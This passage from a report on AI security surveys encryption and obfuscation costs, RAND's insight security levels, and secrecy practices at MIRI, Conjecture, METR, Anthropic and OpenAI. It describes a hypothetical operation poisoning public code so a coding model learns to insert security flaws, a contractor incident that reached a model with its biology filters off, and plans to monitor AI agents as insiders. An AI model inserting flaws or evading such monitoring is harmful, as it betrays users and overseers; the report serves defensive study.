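| Multi-party, three parties | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Both methods combined, two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

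Without protection, a model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. The times for two parties and a helper understate the total, because they leave out the keys that the helper must deliver beforehand. For a model of this size, those keys total about 1.4 terabytes and take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The time for homomorphic encryption falls to under 8 minutes per token if 32 queries share the work.

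Most homomorphic systems also need the key holder's help after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by running entirely on the server. The system ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. On one Nvidia H100, it took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds for each token, so a 100-token answer would take over 16 hours. Without the paper's optimisations, each token would have taken almost nine times as long.

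These times are for running a finished model. Das and colleagues put the penalty for a 70-billion-parameter model between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. Even a thousandfold penalty on training would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $100 billion. A project might use these methods to protect a short formula that scores training text, but not to train or serve its main model.

### Making the program itself unreadable

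Obfuscation, the technique that Critch and Krueger suggested, turns a program into a scrambled version that does the same thing. Ordinary obfuscation renames variables and tangles the order of the steps, which slows a reader down but doesn't guarantee secrecy. Cryptographers wanted a scrambled program that would reveal only what anyone could learn by running it.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that people who hold a copy learn only what they could by sending it inputs. They described a program that prints a secret only if someone feeds it the code of a program that behaves as it does. Anyone who holds a copy, however scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and get the secret, but people who can only send inputs have no such code to feed it. The proof rules out a general tool that a project could apply to any component. It relies on programs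 built for the purpose, though, so it doesn't show that every useful program is impossible to hide.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose two programs of the same length always give the same output, as when one computes (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell which of the two they have. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) traces the search for a method, which led to a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai based on well-studied assumptions. It hides as much as any efficient obfuscator can, but how much that is depends on the program.

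Scrambling has a higher overhead than the other methods. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the size of the scrambled program in one early line of work grew roughly as the eleventh power of the original's size, and later as the fifth. At the fifth power, a program ten times as long becomes 100,000 times as large when scrambled. In newer constructions, the size grows much more slowly. Diamond iO, for example, replaces computationally heavy layers of encryption with simpler matrix operations. These figures are growth rates, not running times, and a method with a low growth rate can still have an enormous starting overhead.

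Obfuscation is also poorly suited to development. A developer can run an obfuscated component and build around it, but she can't edit it. Its owners have to make each change in the readable version and then obfuscate it again. Obfuscation is suitable for a finished component that one compartment delivers to another.

### Training a model that nobody can copy whole

Critch and Krueger also suggested that different parties could each hold a physically separate part of a trained system. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme of this kind for people who pool their computers to train and run a large model. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers of the network, called a stage, and passes the results to the next participant. Nobody has the whole model, but a thief could collect the stages one by one by repeatedly leaving and rejoining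 under another name.

To stop a thief from combining stages copied at different times, neighbouring stages keep changing in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 4 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 20. The two stages generate a random number, say 2. The first then multiplies by 8 and the second by 2.5, which still makes 20, and both delete the 2. A thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second after it has 4 and 2.5, which make 10 instead of 20. The real scheme uses random matrices in place of the 2.

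Suppose there are ten stages, with ten copies of each, and a thief controls one machine in a thousand. At any moment the thief has about a 1% chance of holding a given stage. If the stages never changed, the thief would have a 94% chance of collecting all ten over 500 random reassignments. When the stages do change, Long and colleagues' formula gives a chance of about 3 in ten trillion.

Changing the stages every 30 seconds slowed the model by 3% in use and by 1.6% in training. In tests on models with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, the output was almost identical after 10,000 changes. Repairing a mismatched set of stolen stages through further training took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. For a frontier model, this would still be very expensive for a thief, though up to 40% cheaper than training from scratch.

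The scheme protects only the weights. Long and colleagues designed it so that the code and data could be public, but a secretive project wants to keep those private too. The calculation also assumes that the thief never controls more than a small share of the machines. If the holders of all ten stages collude, they have the model at once. A company that keeps every stage in its own data centre gains little, because the same administrators can reach all of them. The scheme is more useful to several organisations that don't trust one another. It is also new, and Das and colleagues note that other researchers have recovered weights from schemes that rely on shuffling instead of encryption.

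### What the 2026 lattice results change

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. It exploits the extra structure that practical systems add to their lattices for speed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, says the algorithm's running time grows as n^O(log n) if the number of structured parts in the lattice, called the rank, stays fixed. Here n is the lattice's degree, a measure of the size of each part. The running time rises steeply with the rank, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thinks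 the practical effect may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth.

CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, the American standard for exchanging keys. The estimate doesn't cover homomorphic encryption, which is probably more exposed than the standards because the attack's advantage grows with the degree. ML-KEM has a degree of 256, while *Cachemir* (2026), a homomorphic system tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, uses 65,536. Homomorphic systems normally have the lowest possible rank. CIRG also mentions separate, slightly improved non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

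Anthropic's lattice cryptography results also affect some obfuscation. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes a candidate obfuscation scheme that relies partly on NTRU, a lattice problem. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) lists a signature standard based on NTRU among those whose strength cryptographers should reassess.

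No practical attack exists, but a thief could store encrypted weights now and decrypt them years later, if they were still worth having. Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure, so a project could switch to those and accept even slower computation. Shamir's scheme is unaffected because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard. Neither enclaves nor the changing stages of Long and colleagues use lattices. For an AI project today, the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires is a much bigger obstacle than the new attack.

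### What experiments on a sealed component reveal

Suppose a project seals its training recipe in an enclave. Dr. Chen, the data specialist in the earlier example, may submit mixtures of text and see how well the resulting models score. She gets the curve she needs without a colleague having to write her a summary, but she also learns something about the recipe from every run. If a sealed component computed 42 + 7x modulo 101, two runs with different inputs would be enough to work out the formula, just as two shares are enough to recover the secret. Real components are far more complicated, but a patient user can still copy much of a model's behaviour from its outputs alone.

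Running times can also reveal secrets. If one mixture trains twice as fast as another of the same size, Dr. Chen might guess that the recipe skips some kinds of text. Nvidia restricts fine-grained timers inside its enclaves to prevent this kind of leak, and it disables the tools that show what the chip is doing at each moment. Developers need those tools to find out why a program is slow. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the chip's debug mode to trace the delays in their own tests. A developer who wasn't allowed to look inside the enclave would have had to guess the cause. They found that the enclave made each small command to the chip much slower, and that bundling the commands reduced the slowdown in their test program from 141% to 4%.

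The risk is greater when developers' own code runs inside the enclave. Code that shares memory with the recipe can copy parts of it into an ordinary-looking result. Attestation proves which program ran, but not that it was harmless. Either someone with access to the recipe must review what developers submit, or the project must keep the developers' code away from the recipe and release only a few numbers per run. With only those numbers, Dr. Chen could see that a run had failed on her data. If the cause was how the data and the recipe interact, she would have to hand the problem to someone who can read both.

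## What does each level of strictness require?

How strictly a project must separate its groups depends on whom it wants to stop. Asking managers to share only what is necessary may be enough against a lone hacker, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit one of the managers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the most detailed published scheme for matching the rules to the attacker. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each a set of protective measures against one class of attacker. They show how Dr. Chen's request for information about the training recipe would be handled at each level.

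The levels are estimates of what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, not recommendations about which level to adopt.

### How RAND built the scale

The levels adapt a scale that RAND published in 2024 for protecting model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues searched the literature, including past cases of espionage, and consulted 20 specialists to find out what had to change in the scale for algorithmic insights. They sent the specialists worksheets for rating possible attacks and defences two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Half of the specialists attended the workshop, and the team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

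This work lists 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. Thirty-eight come from the 2024 scale. Most of the six new ones work because an insight can be small enough to see, hear or remember. For example, a thief might read a screen over someone's shoulder or hide a microphone in a conference room.

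The specialists judged which attackers could use each method and whether defences could stop it. The team turned their yes-or-no answers into combined scores from 1 to 5, then compared the scores for attack and defence. For instance, if a method scored 5 for feasibility and the defences at the matching level scored only 3, that level was probably too weak.

The levels are therefore organised expert opinion, not the result of setting up a company at each level and having people attack it. Only one of the 20 specialists was an expert in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the group was probably better at judging how thieves get in than how much the precautions would slow researchers down. The RAND study refers readers to an appendix for the full ratings, but they aren't there, so outsiders can't check how closely the levels follow from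 the scores.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND's term for an attacker's resources is operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. Each class describes roughly the most that an attacker could put into a single operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
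| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and break-ins | A year | $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

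An insider may have little money or hacking skill but could be a senior member of the research team. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment, although some of the measures differ.

The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations worldwide reach OC5. A company that stops at ISL4 is therefore assuming that no leading state will make it a top priority. A project close to AGI could hardly assume that. The table also classifies attackers by how many people and dollars they have. As AI agents take over more of a hacker's work, smaller and poorer groups will be able to carry out operations that the table assigns to larger ones.

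The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL3 must also meet the requirements of ISL1 and ISL2. It also has to protect its model weights, and may choose a different level for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### ISL1 and ISL2: from open repositories to need-to-know

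At ISL1, the company has good ordinary security but no compartments. Employees need more than a password to log in, the company encrypts their messages, and software on their laptops monitors for intruders. Dr. Chen and every other employee with a login can open the training team's repository and read the whole recipe. An attacker who takes over any one of their accounts can read it too. This is still better than the company with no precautions, where nobody could tell afterwards how many copies of the recipe existed.

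At ISL2, only the training team and people with a clear need can open the repository. Dr. Chen's request for the recipe goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends her a summary instead. An attacker who takes over her account gets only the summary and the data team's files. The company also encrypts every device that stores insights, trains researchers to recognise attempts to steal secrets, and follows a set procedure when someone leaves.

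ISL2 may offer the most protection for its cost of any level. On the earlier illustrative figures, cutting the recipe's readers from 1,000 employees to a training team of 20 lowers the yearly risk of a leak from 63% to 2%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect most of the measures to cost little, and their specialists largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. The weakness is that need-to-know depends on managers' judgement, and a team leader in a hurry can attach the whole recipe instead of writing a summary.

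### ISL3: named compartments

At ISL3, the company lists its compartments in writing and has its computers enforce them. In the example, the training recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE and the data team's work to one called SUMMIT. The names are unrelated to the contents, and the list of what each name stands for is also secret. The login system turns away anyone who isn't on a compartment's access list. Members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment. Files carry labels, much like those in Bell and LaPadula's rule, and the operating system uses them to block copying to unapproved places.

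The compartment's owner approves Dr. Chen's request, and a researcher inside ALPINE writes the summary, so she never sees an ALPINE file. The summary reaches her through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An attacker who takes over the data team's entire computer system gets the same summary as at ISL2. But if the attacker uses the team's accounts to request material from one compartment after another, the pattern shows up in the records.

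That pattern is less useful for catching integrators. Their job is to collect material from several compartments, so a dishonest integrator would look much like an honest one. The monitoring is better at catching someone like Dr. Chen, who normally has no reason to ask for so much.

Other measures at this level reduce how many people and machines hold everything. Administrators get special access only for a particular task, and it expires afterwards. The company splits its most sensitive encryption keys among several holders, as in Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. Its systems assemble the secret components of a program only while a job is running, then delete the assembled version or lock it away.

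The company also bans personal devices and removable drives from this work, and uses software that flags departures from each employee's normal behaviour. These measures make it harder for an insider to copy files or reach other compartments, but a member of the training team will still remember the recipe. RAND's judgement that ISL3 can probably stop insiders is therefore more convincing for a large body of know-how than for a trick that one person can remember.

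Researchers would start to notice the restrictions at ISL3, although defence contractors already work under similar ones. Vetting may be the weak point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would accept commercial background checks at this level, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that most technology companies' current checks are insufficient against insiders. It suggests giving AI companies access to government clearances or something similar, which could also make their compartments more effective.

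### ISL4: separate keys and two approvals

At ISL4, the company no longer trusts ordinary software and hardware to keep its compartments apart. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every computer in SUMMIT still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. The limits on shared systems and the outside assessments mentioned earlier also begin at this level.

Two authorised members of ALPINE must now approve Dr. Chen's request (multi-party authorisation). Her copy of the summary contains a hidden marker that identifies her as the recipient. Staff transfer it on a specially protected machine that re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys and takes more than one person to operate. If she quotes the summary in her own notes, the operating system restricts the notes too.

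The RAND study's claim that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers would learn nothing about ALPINE is slightly too strong, because the summary is on those servers. What Dr. Chen receives and what a thief can take from her team have hardly changed since ISL2. The later levels mainly make it harder to reach the recipe from her team's systems and harder for someone in ALPINE to send it out.

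Requiring two people makes files much safer. If each of the 20 people in ALPINE has a 0.1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, while the chance that at least two do is about 0.02%. This assumes, as before, that people turn dishonest independently, and it covers only files, not what a researcher remembers.

To trace leaks, the company can give people slightly different versions of a recipe or document. Five small details with two possible versions each can distinguish 32 recipients. If a copy appears on the internet or at a competitor, the company can use its combination of details to identify whose it was. But two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences, and a foreign state that uses a stolen recipe in its own laboratories may never let anyone see it. The markers therefore work best at deterring employees who expect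 a leak to become public.

ISL4 also affects how people work and live. Systems that run the most sensitive work aren't connected to the internet, and secure facilities have no Wi-Fi. Employees leave their phones outside some research areas and may have their bags searched on the way out. They need permission for foreign travel and must report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. Employees in powerful positions must take holidays so that whoever fills in can notice any misuse. Developers can't use outside companies' AI coding assistants, though an AI company could presumably run its own model inside the secure network.

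### ISL5: separate buildings, staff and suppliers

At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments are in separate buildings with no network between them. The buildings meet the standard that American intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. Each person works in only one of these compartments, and moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. The compartments' equipment comes from different suppliers, so that one tampered shipment doesn't expose every compartment.

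Everyone with access to the most sensitive insights holds a security clearance from the same country or has passed an equivalent check. Nobody works on insights from home, and some employees may have to live on site. The company doesn't relax the rules even when a system has failed and needs a quick fix.

Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through an administrative office whose staff may handle requests but not read technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, and staff wipe the drive afterwards. An attacker who takes over everything in SUMMIT still has no network route to the recipe and has to recruit someone in ALPINE or break into its building.

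Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the attacker's costs grow with the number of compartments. But an OC5 attacker has enough money and staff to attack many compartments. With a billion dollars and 1,000 people, it could put $200 million and 200 people on each of five compartments, which is 20 times the budget and twice the staff of a whole OC4 operation. This may help explain RAND's caution about the top level. RAND describes ISL4 as likely to stop most OC4 operations, but says only that one could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most OC5 operations.

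Confining each person to one compartment would remove the integrators, who accounted for nearly all the risk of losing the whole in the earlier calculation. But the example ends when Dr. Chen gets her summary. The company eventually has to train a model with ALPINE's recipe on SUMMIT's data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't explain who would run that job, or diagnose a failure, without seeing both.

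The example also treats the data team's own files as the smaller loss. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to copy the model, but an attacker who wants to corrupt it may need only those files. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical operation in which Chinese intelligence takes over several engineers' accounts at an American AI company and works out how the company filters its training data. The spies then fill public code repositories with harmful examples that the filters will miss. The company's next coding model learns to put security flaws into programs for American users, although the spies never stole a training recipe. A project worried about sabotage would therefore have to guard SUMMIT as carefully as ALPINE.

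### Are the strictest levels worth their cost?

The RAND specialists strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, and most saw insiders and spies as the main danger. They disagreed about ISL4 and ISL5. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered such measures essential against a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't report how many people took each side.

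The specialists also argued about measures that would damage productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the expense for a particular organisation. The study can't settle that, because it contains no estimate of how much money or research time any level would take.

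Whether a stricter level is worthwhile depends heavily on those missing figures. As a rough example, suppose the training recipe is worth $300 million to the company, and a stricter level would cut the yearly chance of losing it from 5% to 1%. That reduction would be worth $12 million a year. If the company's researchers cost $300 million a year, a 4% slowdown in their work would cancel the benefit. Many ISL4 restrictions could easily cost more than that.

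But this calculation counts only the company's own loss. If a thief used the recipe to build a dangerous system, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a level that is a bad investment for the company could still be worth its cost to society. Governments therefore have a reason to require or pay for stricter protection than companies would choose. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in protecting models from tampering, and they want the government to help.

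A company also has to decide early, because secure buildings, clearances and separate suppliers can take years to arrange. If it waits until a foreign state makes it a priority target, it will be too late. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, facilities and vetting in advance. The aim is to keep the option open in case the country needs it.

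For the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements meant to make AI systems secure against leading states by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take longest to prepare. Its developers are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough. In the companion page *Open Questions*, they ask whether the government would have to take part, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers.

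The group behind this work includes a team for personnel security, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. MATS, a research training programme, reports that members are now building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. These trials could provide the first practical evidence of how burdensome the strictest level is. But the specialists disagreed mostly about how well researchers work when they can't talk to colleagues in other compartments, which is harder to test than a data centre.

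## What do AI organisations do now?

Several AI organisations limit what their staff can learn about each other's work. Small research groups have described their rules in much more detail than the large AI companies, whose know-how a thief would want most. Some reports about the large companies rely on anonymous employees.

### A wall around the whole organisation

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result internal unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

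MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains the policy with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations. It makes the results more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer any faster, so nobody needs to worry about publishing an idea like that. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to inventing networks that recognise images, although someone can build such a network without thinking much about it. MIRI's researchers were looking for basic ideas about how to make AI safe, and they couldn't tell in advance which kind they would find. It might take years to see where an idea led, so they preferred to wait before publishing.

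MIRI also wanted its staff to talk more freely with one another. Many researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, and reported that they could think more widely at closed retreats and in closed rooms. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. MIRI thus kept research from outsiders partly so that its staff wouldn't have to keep it from each other. This is an argument against dividing early research among separate groups, because nobody yet knows which ideas belong together.

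MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to judge recruits, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors to fund work they couldn't see. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research it had started in 2017, and MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that those research directions had "largely failed". Research this speculative often fails even when it is done openly, so the outcome is weak evidence of how much secrecy harmed the work.

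Former staff also describe secrecy between colleagues inside MIRI. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017, describes a period before the announcement when many colleagues had secret projects. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects. This personal account is contested.

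When research is divided into compartments, a researcher can't ask for a result she doesn't know exists. The executive's role could address this, because someone who knows about every project can notice that two of them fit together. But that person has to understand all the research well enough to see the connection, and so becomes an integrator who could leak a great deal. The ban on asking questions is harder to defend. It concealed only who had a secret project, which would hardly help a rival, and it stopped colleagues from discovering ordinary overlaps for themselves.

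*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a later project, on which Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023. Soares advised the small team but kept most of his detailed ideas about AI to himself because he thought they might help people build more capable systems. As Kwa understood the rules, the team could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his.

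The team found it hard to tell the two apart. Its whole purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any new idea owed something to him. Under Denning's rule, which gives a combined file the labels of all its sources, nearly all the team's ideas would have been restricted. A computer can apply that rule to files because it keeps a record of which files a program read, but nobody has such a record for ideas. Before sharing anything, the team would have had to work out which thoughts it came from, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

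The team members may not even have agreed on what the rule was. In the discussion under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Soares wrote that he had left such decisions to the judgement of one member, Vivek Hebbar, and had perhaps failed to make this clear to the others. Another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

In the same discussion, someone replying on the team's behalf gave a rough estimate of 15% for the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more capable AI. If it would, they put the chance of it spreading to the wider field at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so caution reduced the risk by about five percentage points. The team had earlier put the first figure at 45%,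 which would make the reduction about 16 points.

Secrecy also meant that the team heard important criticism late. When its members talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious, and suggested working openly until the results became impressive before going private. But he also blamed the team's inexperience and its trouble communicating with Soares, and wasn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have saved the project.

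### Separate secrets for separate projects

In July 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which covers information that could speed up the development of AGI. Staff mark each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups about a private one. A new project that might conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret.

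The company's reason was that "trust does not scale". If each employee has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 employees all do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. This is the same calculation as Baldwin and Henkel's tᴺ, but it assumes a much higher risk per person than the 0.1% a year used earlier.

Conjecture divides its secrets by project or code repository rather than by individual insight, because people find it easier to keep track of a few secrets than a hundred. This also hides harmless material that could have helped colleagues. Each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it and any details they have agreed to share more widely. Before adding a name, a member consults the project leader and then gives the others a chance to object. Staff may tell colleagues that they have a secret project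 but nothing more, which avoids the worst effects of MIRI's ban on asking.

One person, the "infohazard coordinator", has access to every secret and private project. At the time this was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's head, and three colleagues were in line to succeed him. By Conjecture's most optimistic estimate, there is a 26% chance that someone leaks if all 30 employees know everything. If only the coordinator does, the chance that one person leaks everything is 1%. The coordinator can also see which project teams should talk to each other. However, a busy coordinator can delay a team waiting to learn whom it may consult, and the policy sets no deadline for an answer.

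Some of Conjecture's rules cover more than research results. The company counts it as a leak if outsiders learn that it is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because its interest could draw attention to the technique. It also asks staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing where possible. This gives hackers less to steal, but the company then has fewer records for tracing who learned what.

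Conjecture wrote the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left defence against spies to later policies. It also treated loneliness as a security problem, because many employees had most of their social life at work, and a person who can't talk to colleagues about the day's work may be more likely to tell someone else. One remedy it considered was to avoid giving anyone only secret projects.

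METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has to keep other organisations' secrets because AI companies sometimes give it access to unannounced models. As of 17 February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and put the level in the name of each document and chat channel so that staff would not have to remember it.

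When a company gives METR access to an unannounced model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model questions and read its answers. They also work on their own secret copy of METR's testing code, so that colleagues who browse the main version can't see the changes made for this model.

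METR warns its staff about slips that could reveal confidential information, most of which don't involve hacking. For example, the title of a meeting may appear on a screen outside the room, or a bet on a public prediction market may show what an employee knows. A truthful "no, we don't have access to that model" also reveals information, because an outsider who asks about several models can then interpret a refusal to answer as a yes. New employees therefore practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR logs slips and near misses.

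METR can divide its work this strictly because it rarely needs to put the pieces together. It can evaluate one company's model without the confidential results of another's. A company that builds a model has to combine its data, training recipe and network design, so it needs more integrators than METR does. METR's arrangement is therefore a better guide to protecting several unrelated secrets than to dividing one large project.

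### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that over the preceding few months the company had begun to limit knowledge of each of its "compute multipliers" to the people who needed it. Anthropic used this name for innovations that made training more efficient, because they had the same effect as having more computers. Amodei said that very few people could then leak all the multipliers, although a larger number could leak one.

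That is what we would expect from the earlier calculation. Amodei added that some of the secrets were one-line equations, which are too short to split. He thought that if all 1,000 employees of a company knew every secret, the company was guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy.

Patel also asked whether Anthropic could stop a state from stealing its model weights. Amodei said a state would succeed if it made the theft its top priority. He wanted an attack on Anthropic to cost more than training a comparable model, and admitted that the company had not achieved this. He was speaking about weights, but a state that determined could also try to recruit one of the few people who knew all the multipliers.

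Amodei spoke publicly under his own name, so there is little doubt that Anthropic had such a policy in 2023. But he gave no numbers, and the company has grown a lot since. Its more recent publications are mostly about hardening and monitoring. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. An unofficial summary, *Responsible scaling policy v3*, reports that Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone, and that the company cited RAND's view that protecting weights from states would require help from national security agencies. So Amodei's 2023 answer seems to have changed little.

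In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. It wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behaviour by insiders, among whom it counts AI models. Including them makes sense because an AI agent that works on several teams' code has the access of an integrator, and one company may run thousands of such agents.

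Monitoring of this kind can support compartments by showing when someone accesses a project that isn't theirs. But it can also undermine them, because a central record of all critical work is a shared system that makes the compartments less independent. An intruder who could read it would learn something about every project. The records would need their own compartment, with fewer readers than any project they cover.

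In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and run some of its normal workloads on them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It did not add matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. These trials could show how much research time strict security takes, a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lacked, but the October update doesn't include it.

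The public version of the roadmap omits details that might help attackers or reveal sensitive intellectual property, but all full-time employees receive the full version. By Amodei's reckoning in 2023, a company that shares a document this widely has probably shared it with a spy. Anthropic may make this exception to its need-to-know principle because the roadmap is meant to get many departments working towards the same goals, and because security plans are less valuable to a rival than a compute multiplier.

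The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April, contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. Compartmentalising the training recipe would not have prevented the incident, because the contractors needed only a key to use the models.

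Most of what is known about OpenAI's arrangements comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had adopted a system called "tenting", in which each sensitive project had a tent and only employees "read in" to it could see the project's code and data or talk about it. Another summary, McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that while OpenAI was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length, only cleared staff could discuss the model in shared parts of the office.

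OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some doors, kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, and blocked internal systems from reaching the internet without approval. McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024. OpenAI sped them up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because it believed DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a method known as distillation. Tents can't prevent distillation, because a rival can copy a model using only the answers that any customer can get.

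The tents made it harder for teams to work together. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said things had improved as OpenAI let more people into the projects they needed without letting them into others. The early tents therefore seem to have been too large. An employee who needed one fact from a project had to be either left out or told everything, and each person told everything became another integrator. Because finer divisions helped, staff seem to have objected more to where the boundaries lay than to having them.

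Conjecture chose large compartments to have fewer secrets to keep track of. That may suit 30 people who can ask the coordinator in person, but at a company with thousands of employees, large compartments shut out many more people who need some part of a project. However, OpenAI would have to spend more effort maintaining its access lists if it used smaller and more numerous tents.

The large companies also limit what they share with outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022 DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Such rules can keep a valuable method from rivals, but companies also use them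 to protect their reputations, so a strict publication policy is poor evidence that a company guards its most dangerous knowledge well. Companies also restrict particular results. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted information about weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

### What company frameworks and laws require

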